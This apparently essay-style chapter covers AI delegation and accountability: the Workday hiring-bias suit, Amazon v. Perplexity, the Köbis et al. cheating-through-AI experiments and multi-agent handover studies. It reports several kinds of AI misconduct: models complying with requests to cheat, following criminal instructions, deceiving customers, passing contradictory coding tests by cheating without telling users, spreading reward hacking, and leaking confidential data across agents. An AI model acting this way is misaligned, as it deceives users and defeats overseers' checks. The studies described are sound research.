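The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting his theory. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled on the amended complaint. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the employment agency theory because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others,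 which would make it their agent. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. If Workday's tools took part in the decision, she saw no reason to treat them differently from a person reviewing résumés in an office.

Lin's reading closes a possible gap in accountability. If a vendor secretly built its tool to reject older applicants, it would be hard to hold the employers who used it liable for intentional discrimination, because they would not have intended to discriminate. If the vendor counted as a mere toolmaker, it might escape liability too, and delegating the screening would then have left no one liable for intentional discrimination.

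Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination, along with one for aiding and abetting under California law. She let him continue with disparate impact, the theory that a practice is unlawful if it falls disproportionately on a protected group without adequate justification. This theory suits software well because Mobley doesn't have to show that anyone at Workday or the employers meant to exclude him. It has lost support in the federal government, though. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC's guidance on the subject was later deleted, and in April 2025 President Trump told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in enforcement. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it.

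On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which let Mobley invite other rejected applicants aged 40 or over to join. Workday objected that the effects of its tools could vary between employers, and Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers could switch features on or off. But Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin found Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so the group could be very large.

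Workday's objection has some force, because it seems unfair to blame the vendor if an employer chose the settings that excluded older people. But a shared tool can also do harm that no single employer would notice, since each sees only its own applicants. An applicant with a hundred rejections may think that a hundred companies judged him unsuitable. If the same software scored him low each time, those decisions were not fully independent. Workday is better placed to compare results across employers, which is a good reason to make it accountable for checking them.

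In January 2026 Workday challenged the age claim on a new ground. HR Dive reports that it argued the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held. The challenge failed at least in part, and Mobley filed a third amended complaint on 27 March. As of late 2026, his theory has survived Workday's main challenge, but these rulings don't establish that Workday was the employers' agent or that its software discriminated against anyone, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

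If both a vendor and an employer are at fault, someone must also decide how much responsibility each bears. Colorado set a rule for this in the 2026 law that replaced its AI Act, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). The rule applies to claims under the state's discrimination law about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The court decides how much of the fault lies with the system's developers and how much with its deployers, the companies that use it.

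Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and puts 30 per cent of the fault on the vendor and 70 per cent on the employer. Under Colorado's approach, each pays only its own share. That seems fair to both companies, but if the vendor has gone bankrupt, she may lose $30,000. Under joint and several liability, which Wilner imposed on the two law firms, she could collect the full amount from the employer. Colorado's approach also requires evidence of who contributed what, and the companies probably hold most of it.

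### Amazon v. Perplexity

Mobley wants a duty to reach the vendor. Perplexity, an AI company, benefits if a permission does. It makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop on the customer's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how this works on Amazon's website:

1. The customer asks the Assistant to do something, such as find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what her browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
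3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. Her browser carries out the instructions. It communicates with Amazon directly throughout, and Perplexity's servers do not.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law.

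Amazon described the Assistant as a trespasser, arguing in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It accused Perplexity of ignoring several demands to stop, disguising automated requests as ordinary browsing, and putting customers' data at risk by routing private account information through its own servers (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Amazon also complained that customers got a much worse shopping experience.

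Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a smaller company and threatening users' freedom to choose. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", or to have an assistant or employee act for you. According to Mondaq, Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its attempts to sell customers more expensive items.

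Both companies have a point. An assistant who hides his identity from a shop that has banned him is hard to defend, and Perplexity's decision not to label its software suggests that it expected Amazon to block the software. But Amazon has its own AI shopping agent, Rufus, and earns money when customers look at advertisements, so it would have reason to keep other companies' agents out even if they were safe.

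### Why the customer's consent may not be enough

To shop on Amazon, Comet needs the customer's permission to use her account and Amazon's permission to use its computers, where the account is kept. The problem resembles Christianson's objection to automatic trust. Amazon accepts the customer, and the customer accepts Perplexity, but it doesn't follow that Amazon accepts Perplexity.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had reached a similar conclusion in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and it caused messages to go out on Facebook with those users' permission. The court held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges compared this to a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe-deposit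 box. If he arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun and the bank throws him out and bans him, the key doesn't entitle him to come back, because his friend can only give him permission to use what is in her box.

Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* when she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. To get it, Amazon had to show that it was likely to win. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises her view that an AI agent may break the law, even with the user's permission, if it keeps entering users' accounts after a website forbids AI agents from doing so. The order never took effect because it was suspended while Perplexity appealed.

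The old maxim about delegates seems to support Chesney, because Amazon gives the customer permission to use its store and she passes this on to Perplexity without Amazon's consent. But the reason for the maxim applies only weakly here. A flat owner chooses her manager for his judgment, whereas Amazon lets almost anyone open an account and probably doesn't care who in a household uses it. If Amazon's permission is personal to the customer, that is mainly because Amazon's terms make it so.

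### The appeal

At a hearing in June 2026, the appeal judges asked whether the agent or the user "accessed" Amazon. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, and that Perplexity was then entering Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, he added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

On 4 August the court set the injunction aside, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".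 Only the customer's browser contacted Amazon's servers, so the customer accessed them, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* as mainly about authorisation, where the judges had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The court feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI-assisted browser.

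The court found that only the customer had entered, so nobody else needed permission, and it did not decide whether the customer's permission extends to Perplexity. The result therefore depends heavily on how the software works. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might decide differently if an AI agent contacted a shop directly from its developer's servers. A customer who typed the same request into both kinds of agent would probably not notice any difference, but the developer of the second kind might be breaking the law.

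On 18 August Amazon asked a larger panel of the court's judges to rehear the appeal. According to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026), Amazon argued that the original panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that its decision could "occupy the field" because there were so few other decisions. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued in the lower court.

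### Amazon turns to its contract with customers

The appeal judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon tried this. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the accusation is about how Comet connects to Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

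The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon compared AI shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

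A contract claim may well succeed where the hacking claim failed. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

But the contract Amazon mentions in its notice is with the customer. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman (not the philosopher who wrote *Experts*) asks what Perplexity's success means for its users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He sees a difficult choice. If websites can enforce any ban in their terms, people may break contracts they have never read. If they can't, a shop has to put up with an AI agent it has clearly refused to deal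 with. Amazon has little reason to sue its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

### When a vendor counts as more than a toolmaker

Workday and Perplexity both argue, in effect, that they only supply a tool and that its user is the one who acts. This argument has worked for Perplexity under the CFAA and has so far failed for Workday. The rulings are compatible because discrimination law expressly covers an employer's agent, while the CFAA covers whoever accesses a computer. The judges in both cases looked for a person or company behind the software and did not treat the software itself as having duties or permissions.

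But Lin asked whether Workday was doing work that employers used to do themselves, while the Ninth Circuit asked whose computer had contacted Amazon's. By Lin's standard, Perplexity looks more like a delegate, because its servers work out where to click, much as a hired shopper would choose an aisle. Perplexity's own comparison with hired labour supports this view, even though Perplexity won because the Assistant is not a person. If a customer gave her password to a human shopper who logged in from his own computer, he would be a person accessing Amazon, and *Power Ventures* might well apply to him.

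There is also a good reason for duties to pass down a chain more easily than permissions. If Workday shares the employers' duty not to discriminate, the employers still have theirs, and a rejected applicant gains a second party to hold accountable. If a customer's permission extends to Perplexity, Amazon loses some control over who uses its computers without having agreed to it. The customer can't pass on more permission than Amazon gave her. But the same reasoning would let a dominant shop decide which assistants its customers may use, and a court might find that unacceptable when the assistant does only what the customer could have done herself.

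The August ruling helps customers less than it seems to. It protects their choice of assistant from one legal threat, but it does so by treating the Assistant's visits to Amazon as the customer's own. If the Assistant orders the wrong thing, Amazon could argue that the customer placed the order. The customer might then try to recover the money from Perplexity, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of claim.

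## An experiment on cheating through a machine

The courts in these lawsuits looked at software after it had acted, but a principal's instructions may already have affected who answers for the result. If someone tells an AI agent to get her the best price and it lies to the seller, she can truthfully say she never told it to lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people use such vague instructions to cheat.

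### Four ways to report a die roll

In the die-roll task, a participant watches ten rolls of a die and reports each number. She earns one US cent for every point she reports, and there is no penalty for lying. Everyone in these experiments saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but earlier studies found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

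The first study had 597 participants in the United States, whom the researchers recruited online and assigned at random to one of four groups:

- One group reported the rolls themselves.
- Another wrote rules telling a program what to report for each possible roll. To cheat, they had to specify, for example, that a one should become a six.
- A third group chose the data for training a program, from three sets of example reports: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one with nothing but sixes.
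- The last group set a goal on a seven-point dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 participants, was the same except that people in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of each group delegated, and the table counts only those who did.

| Method | Participants, study 1 | Participants, study 2 | Honest in each study |
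|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Writing rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

The last figure needs some care because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. People who turned the dial at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time, but they would also have chosen maximum profit only about 14 per cent of the time. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest majority cheated as much as they could, which is at least 28 per cent of the whole group. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats. The dial's layout may have made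 the gap look larger, but it can't explain all of it.

### Delegates who refuse and delegates who comply

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, one set for a person and one for a chatbot. Judging by what the writers said they had wanted, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, about the same share as among the people who wrote rules. They didn't ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person.

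GPT-4 and another 975 people then acted as delegates. The human delegates could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Both people and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions. Some writers wanted ten sixes, and one such instruction ended "please cheat for the maximum". Human delegates complied with 42 per cent of these requests and GPT-4 with 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

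A fourth study replaced the dice task with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Human delegates carried out 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent. In both tasks, GPT-4 complied more than twice as often as human delegates. Principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines this time, wanting them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for human delegates.

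A person who wants to cheat through someone else therefore risks a refusal and also creates a witness. These models were much less likely to refuse, and in a chain where every model complied, no refusal would interrupt the cheating at any step.

Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting in this particular task is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's prompt. Without any added message, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent. Every message made GPT-4 mostly honest in either position. The three newer models still cheated most of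 the time unless the ban came at the end of the user's prompt. In the tax task, any of the messages worked fairly well at the end of the user's prompt, except with Llama.

In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the study published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, points out that users who intend to cheat are unlikely to add a ban on cheating to their own requests. But a company could add it automatically, as the researchers did. That seems feasible for tax software, because its maker knows what cheating on a tax return looks like. It would be much harder for a general assistant, because its developer can't list every form of dishonesty in advance.

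### What the principal gains from being vague

Köbis and colleagues explain the principals' behaviour by what they call moral cost. People forgo some profitable lies because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. Someone who writes a rule turning ones into sixes bears this cost in full, because she has to spell out the lie. With the goal "maximize profit," she can earn the same money without stating the lie. Rahwan compares this to the difference between telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form and telling them to "minimize my tax burden" while looking the other way. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) interprets the result similarly, describing the ambiguity of a goal or a data set as a justification for misconduct.

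If this is right, accountability can weaken at the handover, before anything has failed. Unlike the false citations in Lacey's brief, which were an accident that none of the lawyers wanted, the result here is what the principal hoped for. If asked to explain it later, she can truthfully say that she only asked for profit. Rahwan notes that a log containing the words "maximize my profit" wouldn't show whether the request was innocent or a veiled order to cheat. The principal may still have to pay for the damage, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's answer, but it becomes harder to prove that she intended it. Observers may also see the machine as the main cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people who read about a user who set only a money-making goal thought the harm depended more on the AI than on the user.

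Some of the results don't fit this explanation well. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote rules, even though they had to spell out any lie. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it suggests that delegating a task makes cheating somewhat easier even when the instruction is explicit. They had also expected more people to delegate when the method was vague, but about half did so whatever the method. People seem to have used the cover of a vague method when they had it, but not to have sought it out.

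An instruction in plain English can be as vague as any dial, yet only about a quarter of the writers' instructions were dishonest. One possible reason is that each writer also reported rolls herself and may have wanted to be consistent. Whatever the reason, the 85 per cent who cheated with the dial are a poor guide to how many people would cheat by typing a request to a chatbot. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the evidence for moral cost comes from participants' behaviour rather than their reported feelings.

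### Other reasons people might cheat

People might cheat more through a machine because they think they are less likely to be caught. In these experiments the die appeared on a screen, so the researchers knew the true rolls in every group, and they punished nobody. A written rule and a dial setting both leave a record, so it is hard to see why fear of detection would make people so much more honest with the rule. But Köbis and colleagues didn't vary the risk of detection, and participants may have misjudged it. Uncertainty about detection seems to matter in such tasks. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) varied whether a person or a machine checked the reports and how clear the checking rules were, and concludes that unclear rules may encourage more severe dishonesty when a machine does the checking.

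Alternatively, principals may simply want to leave the method to the machine. A participant might have vaguely assumed that the program had a legitimate way to earn more. Saving effort can't be the whole reason, because turning the dial to accuracy is as easy as turning it to profit.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested this with 788 people and the same kind of dial. Half of them could see a table showing what the program would report at each setting for ten example rolls. They tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among people without the table, and predicted their payoffs more accurately. But they cheated about as much, choosing an average setting of 4.28 out of 7, against 4.09 without the table, a difference that was not significant. Since seeing the false reports in advance did not measurably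 reduce cheating, a mistaken hope for an honest method probably explains little of the cheating.

The labels on the dial affected what people chose. When the ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", 30 per cent of people chose the honest end and 20 per cent the other. When they read "accuracy" and "profit", 11 per cent chose accuracy and 31 per cent chose profit. Participants were apparently willing to have the machine cheat even when they knew what it would do, but many preferred not to choose something called cheating.

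Some of what counted as cheating may have felt to participants like playing the game, though. In a paid online game, "maximize profit" may look like an option the researchers consider legitimate, and people who saw that label did rate high settings as more permissible. The finding would still be relevant outside the laboratory, because a manager who sets a profit target and says nothing about methods can give employees the same impression.

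Even with "cheating" on the dial, 70 per cent of people chose something other than complete honesty. Only about 25 per cent of the rule-writers in the earlier experiments had cheated. The two samples differ, but part of the gap may arise because the dial lets people be slightly dishonest. About a fifth chose the exact middle with either pair of labels.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines, since Köbis and colleagues never had principals set a human delegate's goal with a dial. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment in which people had to choose someone to divide money on their behalf, and tended to choose whoever would give the least away. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see delegates' past reports likewise preferred dishonest ones, and they chose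 fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest people. Track records, which Goldman recommends for finding reliable experts, evidently also help principals find delegates who will cheat.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. The study that recalls the older experiment found, as its title indicates, more cooperative behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must pool money to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends largely on whether a delegate can benefit the person it acts for only at someone else's expense.

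### Small stakes and newer models

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice. The stakes were the same in every group, so they can't explain the differences between groups. But people might behave differently with a real tax return, where the possible gains and risks are larger. The researchers recruited all the participants from one online platform and meant the samples to represent only the United States. After trying both, 74 per cent of the writers said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, and the researchers suggest always giving people that option. But the tasks took only minutes, and people may be keener to hand over a job that takes a weekend.

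The language models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. This matters less for the first two studies, which used simple programs as their machines. The program behind the dial changed numbers at random until they reached the total the participant had asked for. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the dice and tax tasks with current models, but researchers have run related tests.

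In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), experimenters instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions at least half the time. The four that resisted included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had complied with 98 per cent of the requests to cheat on the dice. So a model that refuses to help with a serious crime may still lie when only a few cents are at stake.

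*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a business reason to deceive customers but no instruction to do so. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived customers in most of the areas tested, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several others deceived them far more widely.

The test closest to the dial comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). Models received coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, because one of the tests their code had to pass contradicted the task. Each model made 120 attempts:

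| Model | Attempts in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

The three models that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the contradiction in only 27 per cent of those cases. An honest user who just wants the tests to pass could therefore receive a cheat without knowing it, and a dishonest user could give the same instructions and get the cheat she wanted without asking for it. The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 attempts. A user who hears about the problem can no longer rely on a vague request to get a cheat, and has to fix the test, give up or ask for the cheat outright.

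Users may not always want such a delegate. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Köbis worries that models willing to bend the rules will attract more customers than models that enforce them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others on their behalf. In the model, an AI technology that increases cooperation at first can make cooperative preferences rarer over time, and so reduce demand for itself. This happens even though delegation doesn't change anyone's moral cost.

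Köbis and colleagues also note that their tasks left out teams, in which delegates might learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) offers some evidence on this for AI agents. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared.

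## AI agents that hand work to other AI agents

Written handoff notes limited the spread of cheating, presumably because notes leave things out. But a user's instructions also reach subagents through notes, which can leave out things the user cares about.

### How an orchestrator creates subagents

OpenAI's documentation for software developers describes one version of the process. A developer sends a request containing the user's task and a list of tools, such as web search or access to a database. The model that receives the request is the orchestrator, which OpenAI calls the root agent. The work then goes roughly like this:

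1. The root agent decides whether to split the task. If it does, it creates a subagent, writes its instructions and chooses how much of the conversation so far to pass on.
2. The subagent works in its own context, meaning the text it can take into account. It can exchange messages with other agents and create subagents of its own.
3. When it finishes, its final answer goes straight to the agent that created it.
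4. The root agent combines the answers it has received and replies to the user.

OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of subagents or levels of delegation. By default, only three subagents work at the same time, but a developer can raise that number. A user may be relying on dozens of agents while thinking she is dealing with one.

Every agent in the tree runs on the same model, and in its standard instructions OpenAI tells each one that the others are "equally intelligent and capable". This makes the chain simpler in one way than the one from patient to doctor to model. A user who has good reason to trust the root agent to do a task itself has nearly as good a reason to trust a copy of it. But the copy may know less about what she wants. Copies of one model also tend to share weaknesses, so their agreement is little better evidence than agreement among advisers who rely on the same source.

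Each agent can also use every tool in the request, whatever its part of the job. The developer's own software runs many of the tool calls, and each call includes the name of the agent that made it. A developer could therefore deny some tools to some agents, but she would have to build that restriction herself.

### A sales report in three handovers

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI agent for a board report on last quarter's sales. She sets two conditions: the figures must not leave the company before Thursday's public announcement, and the agent must ask her before using any outside service. The agent has access to the sales database and the web. It hands the analysis to a subagent, which hands the job of making charts to a second subagent. The second subagent uses an online charting service.

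| Who receives the work | What they are given | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The manager's full request, with both conditions | Sales database and web |
| Analysis subagent | "Work out sales by region and get them charted. The figures are sensitive until Thursday." | Sales database and web |
| Charting subagent | "Make a clear bar chart of these regional totals for the board." | Sales database and web |
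| Outside charting service | The regional totals | Its own computers, where it may keep a copy |

The analysis subagent is told that the figures are sensitive, but not that it must keep them in-house or ask the manager. The charting subagent is told about neither condition. It has access to the web, so it sends the figures to an online service that draws good charts. Every agent has followed the instructions it received, and the manager can't tell from the chart where it was made.

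The permissions carried over because the software passes them on automatically. The conditions were only sentences, so they would carry over only if each agent wrote them down again. The manager never authorised anyone to send the figures out, but the system had no way to distinguish what she had allowed from what the tools made possible.

In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a software developer describes a similar chain, in which a charting agent passes revenue figures to an outside service. He calls this "scope drift". He uses "ghost permissions" for access that travels with a request to an agent that uses it, although nobody granted that agent the access. He is working on a protocol to prevent such problems and gives no figures for how often they occur.

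*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents never treat a request from the agent above them as proof of authorisation. That would help only if the charting subagent had some other way to find out what the manager had allowed. The framework also warns that subagents can keep running after someone stops the agent that created them, so the disclosure might happen even if the manager noticed in time and shut down the orchestrator.

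### How conditions get lost

Some of this loss happens without anyone provoking it. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other AI agents, each subagent received only what the orchestrator wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a necessary detail about the input but left it out of every subagent's instructions. One orchestrator omitted the name of the field that would hold a contract, so the finished contract-review program never received a contract. Among builds for this kind of compliance work, those with such an omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

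Orchestrators also send instructions to the wrong agents. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write instructions for a team of agents. In one team layout, the models omitted two handover instructions 8 to 10 per cent of the time and gave them to an agent that should not have had them about a quarter of the time. But in a similar layout, one of the two instructions hardly ever went to the wrong agent.

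Somebody will probably notice if a handover leaves out a field name, because the program will fail, but leaving out a prohibition can make the work go more smoothly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks such as sending a summary to a supplier when the required security approval hasn't arrived. One model identified the missing approval, another wrote the handover note, and a third, which couldn't see the original policy, chose what to do. The researchers varied how the note was written.

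| Type of handover note | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that kept the original structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Summary after several simulated handovers | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Note that left the approval for someone later to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The notes often still mentioned the approval. In one of the researchers' examples, the note described it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the last agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway. Notes that left the approval to someone else led to forbidden actions most often. Similarly, the three lawyers in the Lacey case each assumed that a colleague would check the citations.

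Sun and colleagues then took 64 handover notes, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. The last agent chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. When they restored the full requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do meanwhile, the agent never chose one. Telling the agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6 per cent but left the note unchanged, so the next agent to read it would face the same problem.

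These percentages don't estimate how often agents lose requirements in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the notes to make the requirement harder to preserve. They also told the last agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it. But the direct notes show that the loss can be avoided, at least when someone knows in advance which sentence must be kept.

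A single agent can lose a condition in much the same way. Many systems replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when it gets too long, and OpenAI's system does this automatically for each agent in a tree. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a model whose instructions said to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release but not to carry it out. Runs with and without the full instruction matched for two steps and diverged only after that condition had dropped out of the model's context.

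### What agents disclose to agents they trust

The charting subagent was not told that the figures were confidential, but an agent that has been told may still disclose protected information to an agent it trusts. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 chains of interaction in which one agent held protected information and another asked it for help. In one example, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team for next quarter's budget. The other agent holds each team member's name, salary and home address, but only has to give the total.

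The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, partly by telling it in plain words, for instance, that it didn't trust the other agent at all or trusted it very much. They counted how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required. The figures below are for four models running on the same software.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
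| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Nothing about the second agent's job or its entitlement to the information changed between the columns. In effect, the models treated trust as authority.

However, part of the rise comes from the design. The trust setting also changed how strictly the agent refused and how much detail it gave, and telling a model that it trusts someone highly comes close to telling it that it may share. The measure is also strict. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the password. Many people would share it, but doing so counts as a leak.

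In some individual scenarios, however, agents disclosed too much less often at high trust than at low trust. In one, DeepSeek did so 80 per cent of the time at low trust and 40 per cent at high trust. The software connecting the agents also affected the results. At low trust, DeepSeek's overall rate was 12 per cent with one package and 38 per cent with another. Adding an agent to check replies before they went out roughly halved Llama's rate at high trust, to 36 per cent.

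Security researchers have also found that some models accept requests from another AI agent that they refuse when a person makes them.

### Learning which agent is reliable

Xu and colleagues assigned trust to their agents without giving them any grounds for it. People usually base trust on experience. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can do the same. They gave a model a question, two other agents' answers, and a record of those agents' answers to five earlier questions. One agent had got all five right and the other had got all five wrong.

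Small models trained on this task got better at it, but apparently not by using the agents' track records. The researchers tested this by swapping the two agents' roles on the final question, so that the reliable one was now wrong. A model that relied on track records should have done much worse. But when one of the models could see the other agents' reasoning, the swap lowered its accuracy on mathematics only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent, and its accuracy on coding rose slightly, so it was judging the answers themselves. Its judgement wasn't very independent, though, since its accuracy fell to 49 per cent on mathematics and 32 per cent on coding when both agents were wrong.

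Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the record and wrote an assessment of each agent. It then saw the new question, the agents' answers, and its own assessment. This kept a persuasive answer from influencing the model before it had assessed the agent giving it. The same small model, trained to pick out the reliable agent, now answered every test question correctly in both subjects.

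Larger models picked out the most reliable of four agents more than 85 per cent of the time without extra training. In a test where the other three agents gave deliberately wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of science questions rose from 90 to 100 per cent, a gain of only four correct answers out of 40.

Gemini 3 Flash now trusted the agent with a good track record, as Goldman advises, which left it vulnerable to that agent's mistakes. When that agent was wrong, the model's accuracy fell by more than 40 points.

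It is unclear how much this would help an orchestrator. A subagent it has just created has no record of its own, only its model's, and in OpenAI's system all the agents run on the same model. Zhou and colleagues also found that two Gemini models gained little from other agents' answers when the best of those agents was a Gemini model. They suspect this was because the models knew the same things.

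### Reports that the work is done

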